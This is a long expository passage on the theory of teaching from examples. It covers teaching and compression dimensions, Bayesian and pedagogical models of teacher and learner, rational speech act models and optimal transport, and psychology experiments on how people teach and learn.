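Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether a fixed multiple of d is enough. The largest known ratio of recursive teaching dimension to VC dimension was then 3/2, in Warmuth's class, and later examples have raised it only modestly. The question was still open in November 2026, when Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still cited the quadratic result in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*.

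Sample compression is a close relative of teaching. One party receives a labelled sample and passes on a few of its examples, perhaps with a short string of extra bits, and another party has to recover every label in the sample from them. Cai and colleagues prove that roughly d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are always enough, a theorem that a system of AI agents found autonomously. The proof doesn't settle the question about teaching, where the teacher may use any point, not only those in a given sample.

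Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, investigated why progress stopped at d². All the general proofs build a teaching set greedily, adding at each step the k labelled points that leave the fewest hypotheses. Compton and colleagues constructed families of rectangles for which this does no better than halving when k is 1. For larger k, up to a small multiple of d, they found classes where the greedy set still grows with the size of the class. These classes have small teaching sets, but the greedy method does not find them. The result is therefore evidence against this method of proof and does not bear on whether the linear conjecture is true.

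A bolder conjecture is that no-clash teaching never needs more than d examples. Warmuth's class is consistent with it. To teach a set of just two neighbours, the teacher shows both as "inside". To teach a set of two neighbours and the point opposite them, the teacher shows the opposite point and the neighbour that comes first clockwise. No two of these lessons clash, so two examples are enough for no-clash teaching, while recursive teaching needs three.

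Liu and Li announced a proof of the conjecture for all finite classes in April 2026, but it has a gap. One step requires every finite class to have a hypothesis that some set of d labelled points singles out, and Warmuth's class has none. In October, Khazaliya and Kuske still described the question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026). They proved the conjecture for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where each hypothesis consists of a node and its direct neighbours. Two examples always suffice for these networks, whatever their size, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

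### Weighing loss against effort

All these measures assume that the learner must end up with exactly the right hypothesis and that the number of examples is the only measure of effort. Zhu drops both assumptions by having the teacher minimise the learner's loss after the lesson plus the effort of teaching. The loss can be any measure of how far the learner ends up from the target. The effort can include preparing the examples and absorbing them. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, Zhu measures the loss by −ln P(h* | D), where h* is the true hypothesis and D is the lesson. This loss is zero if the learner becomes certain of h*.

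Suppose the learner on the board starts with equal belief in all 3,025 rectangles and treats the examples as ordinary labelled data. After a lesson, it spreads its belief equally over the rectangles that still fit, so the loss is the logarithm of their number. The teacher minimises this loss plus a penalty for each example. With a penalty of 1, the total is ln 144 + 2 = 6.97 for the two corners and 0 + 6 = 6 for the full set of six. Leaving the cell above the rectangle out of the full set is better, because two rectangles then still fit and the total is ln 2 + 5 = 5.69. The sixth example would reduce the loss by only 0.69 and add a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the full set is best, because its total of 0.6 is less than the loss of 0.69 from leaving even two rectangles. Zhu shows in general that when the penalty is small enough, the best lesson is a smallest teaching set, so the teaching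 dimension is a special case.

The best examples depend on the effort term. To teach a threshold with two patients, the teacher would ideally choose one on each side, as close to it as possible. If the learner can't easily tell similar patients apart, Zhu adds an effort term equal to a constant c divided by the distance between the two. The best distance is then c, so the teacher gives up some precision to make the contrast easier to see.

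The number of examples needed also depends on the learner's starting beliefs. In one of Zhu's calculations, the target is a set of proportions, 10%, 30% and 60%, as for three colours of sweets in a bag. The learner's prior is equivalent to having seen 6, 3 and 1 sweets of those colours, nearly the reverse of the truth. If examples take no effort, the teacher overwhelms the prior with more than 3,000 of them. If each example adds 0.3 to the effort, the best lesson found has only ten sweets, in the numbers 0, 2 and 8. Its total of loss and effort is 2.65, compared with 4.51 for a faithful sample of 1, 3 and 6. The teacher exaggerates because the learner will average the lesson with its old beliefs. When a learner is too sure of a wrong answer, the best choice can be to give no lesson, because the small improvement wouldn't justify the effort.

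Zhu's framework therefore still includes a loss, but the teacher minimises it rather than the learner. The learner updates its beliefs from the examples it sees, and the teacher chooses the examples that will lead to the lowest loss.

This method requires a teacher who knows the target, the learner's prior and how the learner will react to every possible lesson. Zhu calls this a strong assumption and such a teacher almost omnipotent. The method applies to a maximum-margin learner or a neural network only if the teacher can predict its reactions equally well.

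### Learners who make mistakes in checking

Most of this theory also assumes that the learner can tell without error whether an example fits a hypothesis. People and language models can't always do so. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of teaching "numbers ending in 7" with 27. A learner who mistakes 27 for a prime will think the example also fits "prime numbers". A teacher who expects this can show that 13 doesn't belong, since few learners are unsure whether 13 is prime.

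A single such error can permanently eliminate the correct hypothesis if the learner discards any hypothesis that seems not to fit an example. Telle and colleagues propose a learner that instead counts how many examples seem to fit each hypothesis and chooses the hypothesis with the highest count. They judge the teacher by whether the learner probably ends up with an approximately correct hypothesis. This is Valiant's criterion, except that the randomness comes from the learner's checks rather than from the sampling of examples.

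In one worked case, two hypotheses disagree on both of two possible examples. The learner misjudges the first example 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, independently for each hypothesis. Without errors, either example would be a teaching set, so a teacher would have no reason to prefer one or to show both. With errors, a single example succeeds only if the learner correctly accepts the true hypothesis and rejects the false one. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first example and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the second. Showing both raises the probability of success to 0.893, counting a tie as a failure. But if the learner misjudged the second example 40% of the time, adding it to the first would lower the probability from 0.81 to 0.745.

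Telle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, with reasoning set to the minimum. The five hypotheses were the sets of multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, up to 1,000. The researchers first measured the model's errors by asking it 20 times, for each number and divisor, whether the number was divisible by that divisor. Then they taught with a single number divisible by exactly one of the five, and asked the model 100 times which one it was. On numbers the model had checked reliably, its failure rate was always below 10% and often zero. A teacher who ignored the checking errors could pick a number on which the model failed more than half the time, and on some numbers it failed every time. Two simple rules for choosing reliable examples found numbers with failure rates of 2% or less for all five hypotheses.

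This first task involves hardly any learning from examples, because the question about the lesson is a question about division. In a harder version, the model saw two numbers and had to name the divisor that divides one but not the other. Lessons chosen by the same two rules failed between 39% and 100% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing among the five divisors. Telle and colleagues had expected the rules to help less here, because the model also has to combine the two facts, and its errors in checking each fact predict only part of its failures.

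## What can a learner infer from a teacher's choice of examples?

The shortest lessons in recursive and no-clash teaching work because teacher and learner have agreed in advance how to interpret the examples. Without such an agreement, a learner can sometimes work out what the examples mean by asking why a helpful teacher would have picked this example and not another. Shafto and colleagues expressed this reasoning as two linked equations, one for the teacher's choice and one for the learner's inference.

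### Three sampling assumptions

The likelihood in Bayes' rule depends on how someone selected the data, and Shafto and colleagues compare three possibilities.

Under weak sampling, an object is drawn at random from everything available and then given its correct label. Each of the n objects has probability 1/n whatever the concept, so an example only rules out the concepts it contradicts. Under strong sampling, the object is drawn at random from the members of the concept. If the concept h has |h| members, each has probability 1/|h|, so an example favours the smaller of the concepts that contain it. In the blood-test example, the clinic that picked someone from the whole population used weak sampling, and the clinic that picked an ill patient used strong sampling.

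Under pedagogical sampling, the probability that a teacher chooses an example depends on how much it would help the learner identify the right concept, and therefore also on which other concepts the learner might confuse with the right one.

On the 10-by-10 board, 144 rectangles contain the two marked corners. A learner who assumes weak sampling gives the teacher's rectangle a probability of 1/144, or 0.7%. Assuming strong sampling raises this to about 3.5%, because a larger rectangle would have been less likely to produce these two cells. Both probabilities are far below the confidence most people would feel.

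### The teacher's rule and the learner's rule

The teacher chooses data d to convey a hypothesis h according to

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The teacher scores each possible lesson by how strongly the learner would believe the truth after seeing it, raises the score to the power α, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the lessons that are true of h. If α is 1, a lesson that leaves the learner twice as sure of the truth is twice as likely to be chosen. As α grows without limit, the teacher gives only the best lesson.

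Always giving the best lesson is ideal if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks. Shafto and colleagues use the softer rule because it works reasonably well even when the teacher is slightly wrong about the learner. They set α to 1 throughout.

The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's rule as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who samples at random, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher who expects that learner would choose, and repeat until the probabilities stop changing. The result is a fixed point, where the teacher's rule and the learner's rule each follow from the other. On the board, if the learner always infers the tightest rectangle, the teacher's best choice is to mark opposite corners, and if the teacher always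 does that, the tightest rectangle is the right inference.

### A worked example

Suppose that concept 1 is {a} and concept 2 is {a, b}. For instance, a might be a Dalmatian and b a poodle, and the learner wants to know whether a new word means "Dalmatian" or "dog". The teacher gives one positive example, and it is a. The two concepts have equal priors, which cancel, so the learner's belief in concept 1 is

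P(a | concept 1) / [P(a | concept 1) + P(a | concept 2)]

With weak sampling, a has probability 1/2 under both concepts, so the learner's belief in concept 1 is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. With strong sampling, a has probability 1 under concept 1 and 1/2 under concept 2, so the belief is 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Now let the teacher take that second learner into account. A teacher of concept 1 has only a to show. A teacher of concept 2 can show a, which would leave the learner with a belief of 1/3 in concept 2, or b, which would make the learner certain of it. With α = 1 the teacher shows a with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who expects this has a belief in concept 1 of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5 after seeing a. Further rounds repeat the same two steps:

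| Round | Probability that a teacher of {a, b} shows a | Belief in {a} after seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/2 | 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4 | 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5 |
| 2 | (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6 | 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7 |
| 3 | (1/7) / (1/7 + 1) = 1/8 | 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9 |

After k rounds the belief is (2k + 2)/(2k + 3). It approaches 1 slowly, taking 49 rounds to reach 99%. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) start the same example from the weak-sampling belief and get 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, with the same limit.

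### Several fixed points

The equations can have more than one solution. For the child who may be allergic to milk, nuts, both or neither, the no-clash lessons assign each hypothesis one of its two true facts, and a second code assigns it the other. Both codes are fixed points, and so is choosing at random between the two facts.

With α = 1, every mixture of the codes is also a fixed point. If parents follow the first code 60% of the time, a babysitter who hears "milk, no reaction" should assign 60% probability to "neither" and 40% to "nuts only". A parent who expects the babysitter to believe this will keep following the first code 60% of the time.

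Shafto and colleagues get a single answer by specifying where the mutual reasoning starts, usually with random sampling. In the allergy example, that start favours neither code, so the reasoning changes nothing and the babysitter still gives probability 1/2 to each of the two hypotheses that fit the fact. This limits the collusion discussed earlier, because reasoning from a random start cannot produce an arbitrary code. But it can amplify an existing habit. With α = 2, a 60% leaning becomes 69% after one round and 84% after two, and continues towards 100%.

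Yang and colleagues studied problems with α = 1, equal priors and as many possible lessons as hypotheses. They showed that mutual reasoning ends in certainty exactly when the lessons and hypotheses can be ordered to make their table triangular. Such an order corresponds to the order of removal in recursive teaching. In the worked example, b fits only concept 2, and once concept 2 is removed, a fits only concept 1. The allergy example has no such order, and neither do problems with normally distributed noise, where every dataset has at least a small probability under every hypothesis.

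### Speakers and listeners

Listeners can make similar inferences in conversation. Suppose a table holds a blue circle, a blue square and a green square, and someone asks for "the blue one". A listener may think the blue square is more likely, because a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, modelled this inference with a speaker who chooses among the true words with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects each word fits. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a square of another colour. "Blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one, so a speaker who means the circle says "blue" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A listener who hears "blue"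 and has equal priors therefore assigns the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

The speaker's rule is the teacher's rule in another form. Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) derives it from a speaker who weighs how informative a word is against the effort of saying it. A word's informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would assign to the intended object. When all words take equal effort, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to the listener's probability raised to the power α.

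Linguists and psychologists call this approach the rational speech act framework, or RSA. The *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes the basic RSA model as three layers of inference: a literal listener, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a listener who reasons about that speaker. The second listener corresponds to the pedagogical learner after one round.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online, each of whom bet on one set of three objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use. A second group bet on which object an unknown word referred to, and these bets measured how much each object stood out and supplied the model's priors. A third group, the listeners, bet on which object a known word referred to. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the listeners' bets. The listeners' figure fell to 0.87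 when cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 were excluded. The lower figure is a better test of the model, because knowing what the words mean is enough to get many of the excluded cases right.

Shafto and colleagues point out that teaching differs from these games in some ways. A word is an arbitrary sign, whereas a Dalmatian is an example of a dog in any language. The speaker also wants to pick out one object, while the teacher wants to convey a general concept. Frank and Goodman assume that both sides already know the vocabulary. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013) combine the two problems in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*. Their learner works out what words literally mean by inferring why speakers use them.

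### Cooperative communication as optimal transport

With equal priors and α = 1, each round of reasoning rescales a table with lessons as rows and hypotheses as columns. Dividing each row by its total gives the learner's beliefs, and dividing each column by its total gives the teacher's choices. Yang and colleagues recognised this as Sinkhorn scaling, which mathematicians had analysed in the 1960s.

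Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that the scaling converges for every finite table in which each lesson fits some hypothesis and each hypothesis has some lesson. They also showed that cross ratios determine the limit for tables with as many rows as columns. Suppose two lessons both fit two hypotheses, and a teacher initially gives the first lesson 80% of the time for hypothesis 1 and 50% of the time for hypothesis 2. The cross ratio of this table is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 4, and multiplying a row or column by a constant doesn't change it. In the limit, a learner who sees the first lesson believes hypothesis 1 with probability p, and by symmetry the cross ratio is p²/(1 − p)². Setting this equal to 4 gives p = 2/3, as it would for any other two-by-two starting table with a cross ratio of 4.

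Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, connected the procedure to optimal transport. In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here probability takes the place of earth. A teaching plan gives a joint probability to every pair of lesson and hypothesis, and its totals have to match the priors on each. Using lesson d for hypothesis h costs −ln P_learner(h | d), plus any expense of giving the lesson. The best plan minimises

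average cost − (1/λ) · entropy

where the entropy measures how widely the plan spreads its probability. Like α, the number λ determines how strongly the teacher favours the best lessons. Sinkhorn scaling finds the best plan for any priors, not only equal ones.

Several models can be compared by how many steps of this scaling they run. Shafto and colleagues run it until it converges, RSA models stop after one or two steps, and Zhu's machine teaching takes one step and then picks the best lesson. The number of steps can matter a lot. If "two" literally means "at least two", it is also true of three red apples, just as a belongs to {a, b}. In a simulation of number words for up to three apples, full scaling assigned each number its own word. After one step, the listener's average probability of recovering the right number was only 0.5. For the word "some", both versions predicted that listeners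 would infer "not all", as people did in an earlier experiment, so we can't tell from those data how many steps people take.

### When teacher and learner assume different things

The model assumes that the teacher and learner have the same priors, consider the same hypotheses and reason to the same depth. A learner can be wrong to assume any of these.

We consider depth first, using the Dalmatian example. The table below gives the learner's logarithmic loss, averaged over the two concepts and the teacher's choices. The literal learner assumes strong sampling. The helpful teacher and the pedagogical learner are the ones from round 1.

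| | Literal learner | Pedagogical learner |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher picks at random | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Teacher picks helpfully | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The pedagogical learner does better with a helpful teacher and worse with a random one. On average, it does better if more than about 57% of teachers are helpful. Deeper reasoning makes both differences larger. After three rounds, the loss with a random teacher is 0.61. A learner who had reasoned to the point of certainty would have an infinite loss whenever a random teacher of {a, b} showed a.

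Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the order in this table holds for any task in which teacher and learner share a payoff, though they wrote about robots that learn goals from people. Each learner is the best possible reply to the teacher it expects, so switching away from the matching learner in either row can't improve the result. The helpful teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as the random teacher does. Therefore, a learner that takes a helpful teacher literally does at least as well as one that reads intentions into a random teacher's choices. Which learner to build still depends on how common helpful teachers are.

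The teacher and learner may also start from different tables or priors. Wang and colleagues proved in their transport paper that small differences lead to small changes in the best plans when λ is fixed, but a large λ magnifies these changes. Suppose a parent leans 55% towards one allergy code and the babysitter expects a 55% leaning towards the other. With λ = 1, the babysitter's average belief in the truth is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, hardly worse than without a code. As λ grows, each treats a different code as certain and this average falls towards zero. In simulations with 100 hypotheses and λ = 1, fully converged plans withstood changes to 3% of the table better than one-step plans did. This doesn't conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, because the simulated teacher and learner reasoned to the same depth.

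Disagreement between teacher and learner is more serious when examples are taught one at a time. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020), the teacher and learner both recompute the table after every example, starting from the learner's latest beliefs. If they began with the same priors and table, the learner's belief in the truth converges to 1. In simulations with 20 hypotheses, this belief generally rose faster than that of an ordinary Bayesian learner whose examples came from a fixed distribution. Both the teacher and the learner differed in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better interpretation.

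If the learner's prior differs from the one the teacher assumes, the learner may never recover. An ordinary Bayesian learner can overcome a poor prior with enough random examples. In the sequential model, however, the teacher tracks beliefs that the learner doesn't have. Once the teacher calculates that the learner is certain, it considers all examples equally good and picks among them uniformly at random. The learner still treats them as deliberate choices and becomes certain of a hypothesis that may be wrong. From simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the failure rate stays below ε/p, where ε is the distance between the priors and p is the belief in the truth that the teacher thinks the learner started with. If p is 1/3 and ε is 0.05, that allows a failure rate of up to 15%.

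### Cost and approximations

The calculations grow quickly. A table for the 10-by-10 board needs a column for each of the 3,025 rectangles and a row for each possible lesson. For two-example lessons, there are 4,950 pairs of cells and four ways to label each pair, so the table has 19,800 rows and about 60 million entries to rescale in every round. With six examples, there are about 76 billion possible lessons. Ouyang and Frank describe the same difficulty in terms of nested programs, where the pedagogical learner must run its model of the teacher many times, and each of those runs must run the literal learner many times.

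The simplest way to save work is to stop after one round, as Frank and Goodman do. Ouyang and Frank also shortened the lists by giving learners only three candidate rules for each text pattern and limiting the possible lessons to ones people had written. When the table changes slightly, Wang and colleagues use derivatives to adjust a converged plan instead of running the scaling again. In simulations, this worked very well for changes to the table but only modestly for changes to the priors.

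Sampling can replace sums that are too long to compute. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching with applications to topic models*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) chose documents to teach a topic model, which attributes each word in a document to one of T topics. The exact calculation sums over every way of assigning topics to N words, which takes T^N terms, or about 10^78 for sixty words and twenty topics. They instead drew plausible assignments at random and corrected for how they had drawn them. About a thousand samples reduced the relative error to 5%.

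They applied the method to synopses of 1,000 films. To teach a topic roughly corresponding to war, it selected *Apocalypse Now*, while the two synopses with the highest likelihood were for dramas unrelated to war. However, the method finds lessons for an ordinary Bayesian learner, so it approximates only the teacher's first step, not the further rounds.

People may avoid most of the calculation too. Shafto and colleagues suggest that someone who has taught a subject remembers which examples suit which concepts, and can use that memory when learning from somebody else.

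### A rival to loss minimisation or a better likelihood

The learner in the model uses ordinary Bayesian inference. Ouyang and Frank gave their literal and pedagogical learners the same prior and changed only the likelihood. They were not surprised that the pedagogical learner generally did better, since it had a more accurate model of where the data came from.

The model is also compatible with minimising expected loss if a whole lesson counts as one case. A system could be trained on many lessons from the helpful teacher of round 1, each paired with the concept being taught. If the two concepts come up equally often, the system minimises its expected logarithmic loss after seeing a by assigning {a} a probability of 4/5. It could learn this from the frequencies alone, without representing anybody's intentions. In the transport version, too, the penalty for a lesson is the learner's logarithmic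 loss plus the effort of giving the lesson.

The model is instead an alternative to minimising empirical loss within a single lesson, under which {a} and {a, b} tie, as the 144 rectangles did.

This likelihood still differs from the usual kind because the probability that a teacher shows example a depends on what the teacher expects the learner to conclude, whereas the probability of a blood reading doesn't depend on how the laboratory will interpret it. If the learner starts interpreting lessons differently, the teacher may start giving different ones, so data from past lessons can become a poor guide to later ones. The order of the examples also matters in the sequential model, whereas a Bayesian learner who assumes independent draws reaches the same beliefs in any order.

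A model of the teacher that predicts lessons better does not always lead the learner to better conclusions. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two hypotheses and nine observed lessons, in which one model gives the lessons four times the probability that another does. But when the learner uses these models to infer the hypothesis behind each lesson, the better predictor gives the nine correct hypotheses a joint probability of 0.125, and the worse one gives them 0.148. This happens because the learner assumes equal priors, although one hypothesis came up twice as often as the other, and the worse model's error happens to compensate. With the right priors, the better predictor would also reach 0.148.

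A model that better predicts how real people teach may not help a robot infer their goal. In Milli and Dragan's experiment, people who had been asked to teach gave demonstrations to simulated robots. The literal robot identified the goal at least as often as the pedagogical one, even though the pedagogical model predicted the demonstrations better. A model that mixed literal and helpful behaviour predicted them better still but didn't improve the robot's inferences.

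## Do people teach and learn from examples in this way?

If the model of a helpful teacher is right, teachers should choose examples that rule out whatever the learner might confuse with the right concept, and learners should draw stronger conclusions from the same examples if they think a teacher chose them. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly with small artificial tasks, and learners have matched the model more consistently than teachers have.

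### Rectangles, lines and switches

Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a computer version of the rectangle game. Eighteen began as teachers. Each saw a rectangle and clicked on points that would help somebody else to find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The researchers compared the density of inside points in the rectangle's corners with the density in the rest of it. Random clicking would have given each area a share of 0.5, after adjusting for size. The corners got 0.87 and the rest 0.13. Nearly all the outside points (0.97 by the same kind of measure) were close to the rectangle's edge.

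All 73 students then acted as learners. The 18 former teachers and 26 others saw pairs of points, heard that a teacher had chosen them, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher had in mind. The remaining 29 had no teacher, and instead clicked on two points of their own and found out whether each was inside. When both points were inside, students with a teacher, unlike those without one, tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. Students with a teacher also drew the rectangle's edges close to the outside points. But when one point was inside and one outside, only the former teachers put the inside point towards a corner.

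A weakness of the comparison is that the students without a teacher both saw different points and heard a different story. They had chosen their own points, although Ouyang and Frank describe them as having seen the helpful points under a false description. The second experiment by Shafto and colleagues separates these two differences. It used 27 cards, each showing a line, and 28 students chose three cards to teach somebody how long such lines tend to be. Nearly half picked one of the six shortest, one of the six longest and one from the fifteen in between. Three cards drawn at random would fit this pattern about 18% of the time.

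Another 84 people saw three of the cards and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong with them. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random cards. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were random. People who thought a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind they saw, as the model predicts. A teacher would show the extremes, so the set probably has no lines much longer than those shown, whereas a random sample has probably missed the longest ones.

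A third experiment, with 86 students, used three imaginary devices with hidden connections. Teachers could switch on one device twice, or two devices once each, to show how the three were connected, and their choices correlated with the model's at 0.94 or above for every type of connection. Learners saw some ambiguous cases. Suppose somebody switches on device 1 twice, and devices 2 and 3 come on both times. Device 1 may control both of the others, or it may control device 2, which controls device 3. A teacher showing the chain would have switched on device 2 as well, so the repetition suggests that device 1 controls both. Students who thought a teacher had made the choice preferred this answer, but those who thought they were watching somebody explore did not.

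In harder cases, where a connection had unexpectedly failed or worked, only the students who had taught before learning reached the predicted conclusion. Teaching first therefore helped in both the rectangle and the device experiments, as it would if learners relied on their memory of good examples.

### Editing one example into the next

Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people to teach something more complex, patterns in text. Each person taught four patterns, including "anything in square brackets", and wrote between 1 and 13 strings for each. The researchers grouped strings that differed by one or two edits. Lessons contained an average of 3.27 such groups, compared with about 5 expected by chance. In 102 of 130 groups, the first string fitted the pattern, and teachers usually finished one group before starting another.

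Many of the strings that didn't fit were near misses, such as an opening bracket and some text with no closing bracket. Teachers in the rectangle game also put their outside points near the edge, but they didn't place them next to an inside point as the text teachers did. The text teachers mislabelled 6.6% of their strings. These mistakes could matter more for a pedagogical learner than for a literal one, because a learner who expects help will read meaning into them.

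Ten new people then tried to guess the pattern from each lesson. Their success varied greatly between lessons, partly because some teachers had given only one example. Some learners also inferred rules that the teachers had not thought to exclude. For the five-digit pattern, a few decided that the digits had to be in increasing order, which is a reasonable conclusion from 12345.

In one of its best cases, Ouyang and Frank's simulated pedagogical learner gave the right answer a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner. There were three candidate rules, so a random guess would have scored 0.33. The advantage disappeared when α was 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used for their predictions. Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may favour the best lessons more strongly than this value implies. Their model of the teacher gives a lesson the same probability whatever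 the order of its examples, so the simulated learner did not use the sequences they had found in people's teaching.

### Starting with the clearest cases

For a threshold on a line, the smallest teaching set is one example close to it on each side. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people choose those two examples. They asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". Participants then held up as few photographs for the robot as they thought necessary. The robot followed their movements with its gaze but, unknown to them, learned nothing.

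Lessons had about eight examples on average, and nobody started near the threshold. Twenty people began with the most graspable object available, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Fourteen people started with one object of each kind and generally worked inwards from the extremes. Another fourteen moved along the ruler from one end towards the other. The last three, all in the group that could speak freely, showed only graspable objects and explained to the robot what made them graspable.

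Teaching from easy cases to hard ones is called curriculum learning. Khan and colleagues explain it by supposing that the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A squirrel and a mug differ in graspability, but also in colour, weight, furriness and much else. Suppose objects have ten features, each measured from 0 to 1, and only graspability matters, with a threshold at ½. The learner assumes that one feature matters and picks at random among the thresholds that fit the examples so far.

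The teacher shows one graspable and one ungraspable object, a distance w apart in graspability and equally far from the threshold. Any threshold between them fits. The two objects also differ by chance on the other nine features, by an average of 1/3 each, and thresholds in those gaps fit too. The irrelevant gaps add up to about 3, so the learner picks graspability with probability w/(w + 3). Its average error is then w/4. If it picks an irrelevant feature, it is wrong half the time. The expected error is

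w/(w + 3) · w/4 + 3/(w + 3) · 1/2

Two objects at the threshold (w = 0) give an error of 50%, because the learner almost certainly attends to the wrong feature. Two extreme objects (w = 1) give about 44%, and the best distance is 0.87. If graspability were the only feature, the error would be w/4, so the teacher would do best to start at the threshold.

More examples soon eliminate the irrelevant features. With two objects of each kind, the chance that an irrelevant feature happens to separate them is 1 in 3, and with four of each it is 1 in 35. The teacher can then choose examples closer to the boundary. In this example the best distance falls to about 0.65 after four examples, 0.39 after six and 0.21 after eight. Moving gradually towards the boundary therefore minimises the learner's expected loss at each step, although it looks wasteful by the standard of the teaching dimension.

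Khan and colleagues worked out this explanation after seeing how people taught. They didn't know how many features participants had in mind, so they compared the behaviour with curves for 2 to 1,000 features. A better test is whether people start at the threshold when the learner has nothing else to attend to, as the explanation predicts. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports such a task with plain lines, in which 56% of teachers started at the threshold. That is a large change from none, although 44% still started elsewhere.

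Zhu also points out that an ideal teacher would need only two objects, chosen to match on every irrelevant feature. Such pairs are hard to find among photographs of squirrels and mugs but easy to make with text, where a teacher can change 12345 to 1234A and keep everything else the same. Teachers may therefore have had the same aim in both tasks, choosing near misses in the text task and extreme examples in the robot task because the constraints differed.

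### Teachers who stay away from the boundary

That explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?*, Stanciu and Fiser (2024) had 80 adults learn to sort pictures of antennas into two categories. Each antenna was a circle with a line across it, and the category depended on the size of the circle, the angle of the line or both. The participants then designed up to six antennas to teach somebody else. They could adjust each feature separately, so they could have made near misses as easily as the text teachers did.

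They mostly designed extreme, unambiguous antennas instead. They labelled 90% of them correctly, but they didn't favour the boundary between the categories, where the model predicts a helpful teacher would place examples. They also showed no consistent order from easy to hard. Many of those who had learned a one-feature rule knew exactly where the boundary was but still chose examples far from it. Stanciu and Fiser conclude that these people were not efficient teachers, though no real learner saw the lessons.

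One possible reason is that teachers doubt whether the learner can tell similar cases apart. Shafto and colleagues show that their model also tends to choose examples far from the boundary if the learner's perception is noisy. This matched the choices people made in an earlier experiment with similar shapes. Another possible reason is that designing an example on a continuous scale is harder than picking one from a set of cards.

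Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, measured people directly against the smallest teaching set. Their participants taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had a certain shape of eyebrow and a certain shape of mouth, and up to fourteen other features made no difference. Four examples are enough for this concept:

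1. an angry face;
2. another angry face with all the irrelevant features reversed;
3. a face that is angry except for the eyebrows;
4. a face that is angry except for the mouth.

Eighty people taught a robot without advice, with the promise of extra pay for the best-performing robot trained with the fewest examples. Only 17 gave a set of examples that singled out the concept, and only one of those sets was as small as possible. Another 80 people got step-by-step instructions. Of them, 41 gave a set that singled out the concept, and 17 of those sets were as small as possible. When the robot had seen the number of examples the best lesson needs, it classified 39% of faces correctly in the first group and 82% in the second.

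The robot was unusually hard to teach because it answered "not sure" unless every rule that still fitted the examples gave the same answer. A person might have guessed the concept after two angry faces. People learn to teach by teaching other people, and a lesson that leaves hundreds of rules open for a literal learner may be clear to a human. But a machine that assumed its human teacher had chosen the best possible examples would often be wrong.

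### Learning a word from three Dalmatians

A child who hears a new word, "fep", and sees a Dalmatian can't tell whether the word means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Jenkins and colleagues (2015) note that no number of examples of a narrow category, such as Dalmatians, can rule out a broader one that contains it.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposed that children assume strong sampling, so that several examples of a narrow kind would be a suspicious coincidence if the word had a broad meaning. If a quarter of dogs are Dalmatians, three random dogs will all be Dalmatians only one time in 64. Adults and children did extend a new word less broadly after three such examples than after one. The rival theories were elimination and association. In association, a child simply links a word with whatever tends to be present when people say it.

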